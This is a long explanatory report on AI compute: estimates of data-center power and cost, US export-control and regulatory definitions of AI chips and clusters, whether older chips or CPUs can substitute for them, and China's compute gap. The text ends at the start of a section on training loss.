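Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so this data center would cost about $3.8 billion. Of that, $2.6 billion is for servers and networks, and $1.2 billion is for land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which excludes switches and other equipment between servers. Dividing by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the estimate has barely changed. The capital cost is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

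### How accurate are these estimates?

Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Even if the chip type is right, the range for the example is therefore 71 to 140 megawatts, or about 86,000 to 169,000 H100e.

Some checks of Epoch AI's model have come out very well. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. But Epoch AI directly knows the cooling capacity in only two cases. In other cases where it could compare the model with evidence such as chip counts, the model's estimates were 77–118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI had partly tuned the model on the same data.

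SpaceXAI's filing allows a more independent check of the chip formula. It lists 210 megawatts of "compute power" for the first 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean server power. At 1,200 watts per chip and a server overhead of 1.53, the formula gives 202 megawatts, 4% less than the filing's figure.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. It now puts the first building's IT power at 369 megawatts, about a quarter as much. Sites like New Carlisle have no visible cooling equipment, so Epoch AI relies on permits, building counts and company statements instead.

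The cost estimates are even rougher. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every site, regardless of which chips the site contains or what price its owner negotiated. A ranking by estimated cost would therefore be the same as the ranking by power.

### Which data center is the largest?

On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle ranked first in IT power, with 1,037 megawatts compared with 946 for Colossus 2. It also estimated that Colossus 2 had more compute, with 1.11 million H100 equivalents compared with 818,000 for New Carlisle. By 30 November, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2, which then led on both measures.

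| Site | Chip owner | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1.18 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 0.79 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1.24 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1.14 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1.21 |

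Second place still depends on whether sites are ranked by power or compute. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute, because its Trainium2 chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The gap is wider at Huawei's Horinger site, which gets only about 0.48 H100e per kilowatt, based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. These ratios are estimates, because at most sites Epoch AI works out the compute from the power and the chips it expects to find there.

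Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts yet another site, Fairwater Wisconsin, first by planned size, with 2,263 megawatts projected for 2028. That would be about six times the capacity of its first building.

The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI compute, but the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first, so most of the compute it has missed is probably at smaller sites. Its coverage is weaker outside the United States, where it could have missed a large site.

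### How fast the largest sites grow

Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single data center grows 3.3 times a year, which means it doubles every seven months. The record for IT power has grown more slowly, by 2.3 times a year since mid-2024, and doubles about every ten months (90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months). Compute per watt at the record-holding sites has therefore improved by roughly 40% a year.

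The power trend is based on six records, from 237 megawatts at Google's Papillion site in Nebraska in August 2024 to 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 in June 2026. Three of the six belong to New Carlisle, which twice broke its own record. Epoch AI projects that the record-setting sites of 2028 will have about half the power that the trend predicts. A separate line fitted to its projections doubles every 20 months, but Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, since plans can change and unknown sites may appear. Colossus 2 has already grown faster than projected. In September 2026, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts to remain the record until February 2027, but Colossus 2 passed it in November 2026.

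### How long they take to build

Epoch AI says the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. Three of the four sites in the table did so, counting from the first land clearing. The Wisconsin dates come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

| Site | Land clearing began | First chips in operation | About 1 gigawatt of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 months | 16 months |
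| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 months | 25 months |
| Madison Mega Site, Mississippi | October 2023 | 21 months | not yet |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | 33 months | not yet |

SpaceXAI got a head start on Colossus 2 by using an existing building. At its predecessor, Colossus 1, 140 megawatts came online in only 122 days. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin data center in January 2025.

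When Epoch AI has no direct evidence of when a building started operating, it assumes a date 150 days after the roof was finished, provided that power and cooling were in place. It used this method to estimate that the first seven buildings at New Carlisle started operating in June 2025. In October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That number fits seven buildings, but the statement came too late to confirm the June date.

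Forecasts have been somewhat optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach one gigawatt of facility power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Its later estimates imply that they reached that level in about March, June and November. Fairwater Wisconsin's projected date for full operation has slipped further, from September 2027 to May 2028.

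## How do laws define AI chips, clusters and data centers?

A law that restricts, monitors or subsidises AI hardware needs a test that an exporter or a data center owner can apply. The US government has based its tests on a speed score for chips, total speed and network speed for clusters, and purpose or electricity demand for data centers.

### A speed score for chips

The US Commerce Control List names goods that need an export licence, and its category 3A090 covers AI chips. The thresholds appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

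$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step counts as two operations, as it does on data sheets. TPP is therefore the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits. Exporters must use dense speeds, add up the speeds of all the processing units on the chip, and use the precision that gives the highest TPP. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one, the operation counts as 8-bit.

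Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. Its dense 16-bit speed is 989.5 trillion FLOP/s, so its TPP is

$$989.5 \times 16 = 15{,}832$$

The 8-bit speed gives the same score (1,979 × 8). For newer chips, the score depends on the bit length used. Nvidia's Rubin scores 64,000 at 16 bits but 140,000 at 8 or 4 bits, and the higher score counts.

Category 3A090 has a stricter class, 3A090.a, and a milder one, 3A090.b. Both classes also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres.

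| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Whether a chip is covered depends mainly on its score rather than its type. The bureau lists GPUs, TPUs, reconfigurable chips and several other families as examples. However, a chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800. A third class, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

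### Why density was added

If the rule used only a TPP threshold, a manufacturer could divide a large chip into several small ones, and the buyer could link them together again. The bureau added performance density in October 2023 to prevent this. Suppose Nvidia cut the H200's processor, which measures about 814 square millimetres, into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be about 19.4, more than three times the limit of 5.92. Nvidia would have to cut the processor into ten pieces, each with a TPP of 1,583, to escape the category, and the buyer would then have ten times as many chips to connect.

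A manufacturer could also lower the density by spreading the circuits over more silicon, but a chip with a TPP just below 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres to fall outside both classes, nearly four times the area of the H200's processor. Adding cheap silicon made with an old production process wouldn't help, because the bureau counts only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors.

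Designers can work very close to such limits. Nvidia's H20, for example, has a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, just below 3.2. Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, which is high in the H20 and makes it useful for inference. The US government imposed a separate licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025.

### The January 2026 rule for China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to export 3A090 chips to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is well within both limits, while the MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just under the TPP limit.

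| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,100 | 4,900 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200, in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 19,200 | No |
| AMD MI455X | 161,200 | 23,300 | No |

Meeting the numerical limits only gets an application considered. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delays and that the order will not divert factory capacity from making their chips. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

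The rule covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company seeking the same chips for a data center in another country still faces a presumption of denial, as does anyone seeking to re-export them to China from abroad. License decisions therefore depend on the chip's location, its route and its owner's nationality, as well as its speed.

Chris McGuire argues that the rule's safeguards will not stop China's military from using the chips or its AI industry from catching up, according to the national security law publication Lawfare. He wants a ban on all AI chip exports to China.

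### Bills in Congress

Congress may soon put its own thresholds into law. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which the Republican Jim Banks, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced in April, divides data-center chips into two groups:

- "Covered" chips include those in 3A090, and also any with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, which would catch the H20. The Commerce Department would have to show Congress each proposed licence for China at least 30 days before approving it.
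- "Restricted" chips are covered chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The department would have to refuse every licence for them.

The restricted group also includes chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reach much lower thresholds, starting at a TPP of 1,600. A new chip as fast as the H200 would therefore be restricted, even though the H200 is not. This removes the incentive to design another chip just below a threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20.

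The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes the bill as codifying the January rule, which is the source of its 21,000 ceiling. But the April text would go beyond that rule by cancelling existing licences for covered chips, including the H200, and blocking new ones until the government had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

In July 2026, the Office of Senator Jim Banks shared a news report that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other bills. The Chip Security Act aims to make exported chips easier to track, and the MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that all three were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. It said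 the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The act's April text sets no end date for its chip restrictions, so the final wording probably differs.

A measure included in a defence bill may still not become law. An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. It passed the Senate in 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final defence package after lobbying led by Nvidia and backed by the White House.

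### A reporting threshold for clusters

The US government's best-known definition of a cluster is in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power to the government. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

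- The machines were in a single data center.
- Data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines.
- Their theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

The network condition excludes a building full of unrelated servers on slow links, but it excludes few AI clusters. Even Nvidia's 2020 design gave each GPU 200 gigabits per second of network bandwidth. The single-site condition could matter more, because a company could train one model across two data centers that each fell below the threshold.

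The same order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need about 12 days to train such a model at peak speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and with it the cluster definition.

### Data centers: purpose or power

A week before leaving office, Biden signed another order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It defined an AI data center by its purpose, as one "used primarily with respect to developing or operating AI". A "frontier" AI data center was one that could, within a reasonable time, develop a model close to the state of the art in performance or in the compute used to develop it. The government planned to lease federal land for such sites.

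Trump replaced this order in July 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which is still in force. It defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that requires more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation. Such projects can qualify for faster permits, federal land and financial support. Projects can also qualify by committing at least $500 million, but data centers must still exceed the 100-megawatt threshold, so this route only helps factories and other supporting projects.

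The January 2025 order's definition depended on a data center's main use, while the July order's depends on the amount of new AI load. A small building full of AI chips met the January definition but does not meet the July one. A cloud data center with 150 megawatts of new AI load and 400 megawatts of other computing meets the July definition but would not have met the January one, because AI is not its main use.

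The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 also bases its threshold on electrical power, but doesn't single out AI. It requires owners of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to publish energy data. In 2023, China's industry ministry and five other agencies published a plan for computing infrastructure that defined computing power as a combination of calculating, networking and storage capacity. The plan set a national target of 300 exaflop/s by 2025, with 35% of it for AI, rather than a threshold for individual sites.

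### Testing one site

Take a new data center with 60,000 H100s on one fast network. Its total speed depends on the precision:

$$\text{8-bit: } 60{,}000 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.19 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

$$\text{16-bit: } 60{,}000 \times 0.9895 \times 10^{15} \approx 0.59 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

The site meets the 2023 cluster threshold only if its speed is measured at 8-bit rather than 16-bit precision, and the order didn't specify which to use. The words "theoretical maximum" favour the 8-bit figure, but an owner could have argued that capacity "for training AI" meant 16-bit speed, because most developers still trained in 16 bits at the time. The bureau's chip rule avoids most of this problem by multiplying speed by bit length.

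The electricity test has a similar gap, because the July 2025 order doesn't specify whether cooling counts as load "dedicated to" AI. Nvidia rates an eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 7,500 of them need up to 76.5 megawatts. Switches and other IT equipment add about 14%, which brings IT power to 87 megawatts. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility draws 122 megawatts, so the site qualifies only if cooling counts. With Google's average PUE of 1.09, a facility with the same servers would draw only 95 megawatts and wouldn't qualify either way.

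| Definition | Result for 60,000 H100s | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090 (each chip) | Covered | In force |
| 2023 order, cluster | Yes at 8 bits, no at 16 | Revoked |
| January 2025 order, AI data center | Yes | Revoked |
| January 2025 order, frontier AI data center | Doubtful | Revoked |
| July 2025 order, Data Center Project | Yes with cooling, no without | In force |
| EU directive, reporting | Yes | In force |

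It is unclear whether the site would count as a frontier data center under the order, because it would need about eight months at 40% utilisation to match the compute used to train Grok 4, and the order didn't define a "reasonable time frame".

Owners also had a reason to avoid passing the 2023 test, since passing meant filing reports, so they would prefer the 16-bit figure. The July 2025 test brings benefits to those who pass, so the same owners would want to include cooling.

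The effect of a fixed threshold also changes as chips improve. Reaching 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits took about 50,500 H100s, but it takes about 5,700 Rubins, which fit in 80 racks. The Colossus 2 data center has about 29 times that capacity. A compute threshold meant for exceptional machines would by now cover many ordinary ones. A power threshold, by contrast, exempts more compute over time. If compute per watt keeps improving by 40% a year, a site just under 100 megawatts will hold 2.7 times as much compute in three years and still fall outside the definition. The frontier definition of January 2025 would have kept pace with progress, but owners could not have determined by calculation alone whether they met it.

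### Why governments regulate hardware at all

Governments could try to regulate data, algorithms or finished models instead. Girish Sastry and colleagues explain the appeal of hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where they identify four useful properties of compute:

- It is detectable, because large-scale training and deployment need thousands of chips and a lot of power.
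- It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold a physical chip, while data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can measure, report and verify it.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits.

These properties would let governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules against those who misuse it.

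The export rules already use the concentrated supply chain to put much of the checking on a small number of factories instead of thousands of buyers. A factory or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a. It can overcome this presumption with performance figures from a designer that the bureau trusts. It can also overcome it if the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and either the factory packages it outside China and other embargoed countries or an approved company packages it.

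The case for detectability is good but imperfect, as the errors in Epoch AI's satellite estimates show. Computing power is harder to measure than Sastry and colleagues suggest, because officials also have to agree on precision, sparsity and the boundary of the facility, as the 60,000-chip site shows. Officials can solve this by writing better definitions, as the bureau did with TPP.

### Efficiency, remote access and smuggling

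Better training methods are a harder problem. If a new method halves the compute needed for a dangerous capability, a developer can reach it with half the chips, and the training run will fall below a threshold set for the old method. Regulators can lower the threshold, but each reduction covers more harmless projects. The problem is partly offset because companies with the most chips can use the new method too, so they will usually reach a given capability first. Hardware rules can then give governments time to prepare before smaller developers catch up, but the rules can't keep the capability scarce forever.

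Remote access makes it harder to keep AI chips from particular users, since a company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one abroad over the internet. The 2023 order tried to address this by directing the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require US cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models, and foreign resellers of US cloud services to verify their customers' identities. Under the January 2026 rule, applicants must list remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. But that condition applies only to chips exported under the rule, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips from a data center in a third country.

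Smuggling is a more direct way around the controls. The Business Times reports that US prosecutors allege Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped divert Nvidia technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A supplier can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, but it can't easily control where they go once it sells them to someone else.

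## Could ordinary or older chips do the same work?

Ordinary processors can do all the arithmetic in AI training, so whether they could replace AI chips comes down to how many it would take and what they would cost. Intel's Xeon 6980P, a server CPU from 2024, has 128 cores, a base clock of 2 GHz and a power rating of 500 watts. Each core has a matrix unit that can do 1,024 16-bit operations per clock cycle, which gives a peak speed of

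$$128 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \times 10^9 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

The table shows what it would take to train the standard example (200 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens) on this CPU and on three generations of Nvidia chips. It assumes every chip runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak and counts only the electricity the chips themselves use.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Power (watts) | Years on one chip | Chips to finish in 30 days | Electricity (gigawatt-hours) |
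|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 6980P (2024) | 262 | 500 | 7,250 | 88,300 | 31.8 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 400 | 6,090 | 74,200 | 21.4 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 700 | 1,920 | 23,400 | 11.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024), in a GB200 rack | 2,500 | 1,200 | 760 | 9,260 | 8.0 |

The Xeon takes 9.5 times as long as the B200 and uses four times as much electricity. At Intel's 2025 list price of $12,460 each, the 88,300 Xeons would cost $1.1 billion. Epoch AI puts the price of the B300, the B200's successor, at roughly $40,000. If a B200 cost the same, 9,260 of them would cost $370 million, a third of the price of the Xeons.

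The gap is this narrow only because Intel has built a small AI accelerator, called a matrix unit, into every core. Without the matrix units, each core can do 64 32-bit operations per cycle, and the job would take 1.4 million processors and 64 times as much electricity as the B200s use.

The comparison also favours the Xeons. With a batch of 16 million tokens, each of the 88,300 processors would get only about 180 tokens per step, so they would spend much more of their time exchanging results and probably fall well short of 40% utilisation. The B200 also runs twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which this Xeon's matrix units don't support.

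### Chips two generations old

The A100 is two generations older than the B200, and people still use it. *EvoSkillRec*, a 2026 paper on recommendation models, reports experiments run on eight A800s, the A100's version for the Chinese market. In the standard example, a developer would need eight A100s to replace each B200 and would use 2.7 times as much electricity. The A100s would have to cost less than $5,000 each to match the B200s on hardware cost.

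Eight times as many chips also need more servers, switches and cables, and failures are more frequent. Still, a company that already owned 74,200 A100s on a good network could train the model in about a month.

### CSET's cost argument

In 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued in their paper for CSET that it was "virtually impossible" to develop cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art AI chips. A shorter CSET brief gives most of the numbers. The argument runs as follows:

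1. General-purpose processors used to improve so quickly that specialised chips soon lost their lead. This progress has slowed, so specialisation now pays off for longer. An AI chip 1,000 times as efficient as a CPU has an advantage worth 26 years of CPU progress at the old pace.
2. Specialised chips are 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as CPUs for training AI models.
3. Smaller transistors use less energy. Over a three-year life, chips made with state-of-the-art technology are at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology.
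4. Together, the two advantages make a state-of-the-art AI chip 100 to 10,000 times as cost-effective as an old general-purpose one.
5. Training a leading model already cost tens of millions of dollars, so a developer with the wrong chips could not afford to keep up.

For the standard example, CPUs without matrix units would cost about 48 times as much as B200s, which is still within the range for specialisation. Xeon 6980Ps would cost only about three times as much, because Intel has adopted much of the specialisation that Khan and Mann described.

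The tenfold penalty for old technology takes years to build up. Epoch AI reports that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, but also that their efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which implies only 29% a year. The gap between the A100 and the B200 fits the lower rate. At these rates, a chip becomes ten times less energy-efficient than the leading chips in seven to nine years. CSET counted any chip with transistors of 16 nanometres or smaller as state of the art, so the 7-nanometre A100 is not old by its definition.

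Computation has also become cheaper. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but Epoch AI calculates that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. Some of this gain appears to come from lower precision. When both chips compute at 16 bits, the H100 is 47 times as fast as the P100, which reached about 21 trillion FLOP/s. It cost six times as much, so it does about eight times as much computation per dollar.

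For chips only a few years old, electricity matters less than Khan and Mann suggested when they wrote that older chips' energy costs "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels". At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and with the same overheads as in the earlier data center example, three years of electricity costs about $6,000 for one B200 and $16,000 for the eight A100s that match it. The difference is a quarter of the price of a new B200, so an owner of working A100s has little reason to scrap them just to save electricity.

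The data center itself is a bigger expense. At Epoch AI's implied $12 per watt of IT power for land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment, the B200 needs $25,000 worth of data center and the eight A100s need $67,000. A building outlasts several generations of chips, so only part of this expense should be charged to any one generation. But a company with a fixed supply of power gets 2.7 times as much computing from it by installing B200s instead of A100s. Khan and Mann's conclusion therefore holds for anyone building a large new site, though more because of space and power capacity than because of electricity bills.

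### How long chips stay at the frontier

Developers' behavior fits this more moderate version of the argument. For Nvidia's V100 and later designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. By that age, a chip does roughly a third as much computation per watt as the best new ones. Developers evidently tolerate a threefold disadvantage for a while, but they stop training frontier models on a chip before the disadvantage reaches tenfold.

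IFP, a Washington think tank, found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still used mainly chips from the H100's generation, although newer Blackwell chips already made up nearly twice as much installed compute. Another think tank, CNAS (2026), argues that chips are so scarce that exporting even older ones raises prices for American companies, which would mean that older chips are still worth what they cost to run.

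### Huawei's chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes China a test of how well substitutes work. The main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, is about 76% as fast as an Nvidia H100, and the newer Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100. According to Epoch AI, Huawei gave the newer chip less silicon, probably so that a Chinese factory could make it in quantity. The 910C relied more on foreign suppliers. A teardown found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from South Korea.

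Epoch AI assumes that the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Ascend is therefore a better substitute in inference, where bandwidth is often the limit, than in training. Feng likewise reported in June 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

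Software is another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Still, utilisation was respectable in at least one test. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports 19.1% for a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion parameters on 384 Ascend 910Cs, close to the 18–21% that Reflection achieved with Beam on Nvidia's GB300s. But the GB300 cluster had 16 times as many chips, and utilisation usually gets harder to maintain as clusters grow.

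The larger difference is in quantity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to sell the equivalent of 23 million H100s.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's Inner Mongolia site, one of the largest in China, has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, which together amount to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This was about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity when they wrote, and is 5% to 6% of Epoch AI's later estimate of that capacity.

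Even so, Horinger's 81,000 H100e could train the standard example in about 18 days at 19% utilisation, if all the chips could work on one job. A run the size of Grok 4's would take more than a year. Huawei's chips can therefore replace Nvidia's for training a large model, but a developer limited to this site could not keep up with those doing the largest training runs.

### Smuggled chips

Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled amount in two ways. The first method adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each handles. The combined estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025, with 90% confidence. The median of 660,000 is about a third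 of China's total compute and eight times the capacity of Horinger.

The alleged cases alone total almost 300,000 H100e, and two of them, involving Supermicro employees and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of that. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court. The overall estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI's median guess is that only a quarter is detected. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, since renting them is generally legal.

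### How far behind are Chinese models?

How far Chinese AI models trail American ones depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

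Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, came closer. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 calculated that it lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but by 4.4 to 5.3 months using Epoch AI's method and preliminary scores. Agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is strong, make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the most recent frontier models.

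Some analysts measure the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These percentages are hard to interpret because a few points on a benchmark can represent weeks of progress or most of a year.

### Two explanations

One explanation for these results is that chips matter less than their sellers and regulators claim. On Epoch AI's median figures, China had about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet its best models are only months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence says Chinese companies take a leaner approach, while American ones rely on plentiful Nvidia chips. Some Chinese developers don't use Nvidia chips at all. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 on Huawei chips, and the model reportedly beat Google's Gemini 3.1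 Pro on several coding benchmarks (Udinmwen, 2026). China Telecom used 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to train a 285-billion-parameter model, according to Radar Digital.

The other explanation is that Chinese developers had more good chips than the export rules suggest, and used efficient methods to make up for the shortage because they had to. Smuggling, stockpiled foreign parts, rented data centers and the developers' own complaints about shortages all support this view. In December 2026, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, announced a 55-fold efficiency gain in two months for the company's M4 model but called limited computing power the biggest constraint in building it, according to Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

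The complaints are good evidence that chips still limit Chinese developers, who probably wouldn't work so hard to save compute if they had plenty. The size of the limit is much less certain, because developers rarely disclose what hardware they used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of what hardware was used to train at least 40% of top models. Among notable developers, only Zhipu AI had documented training on Ascend chips. National chip totals don't help much either, because a smuggled or rented chip could have gone to a leading developer or to a company that doesn't work on frontier models.

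Gains from efficient methods are also hard to tell apart from gains from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. If distillation explains much of their progress, that progress depends partly on the American chips that trained the original models. Scaling01 adds that American companies may be holding back their best models, in which case comparisons of released models understate the gap between American and Chinese models.

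A top Chinese model with fully documented training would be better evidence about substitutes than another benchmark comparison. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). V5 would provide that evidence only if DeepSeek published the model's scores, the number of chips, the training time and the source of the chips' memory and processor dies.

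## How much do better models depend on more computing power?

As China's results suggest, a tenfold advantage in compute doesn't make a model ten times better. Researchers can predict fairly well how much such an advantage will improve a model's guesses about the next token, but much less well how much more useful the model will be as a result.

### What ten times more compute does to the loss

Developers measure prediction error as loss. For each token in a test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, then average the results. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30.

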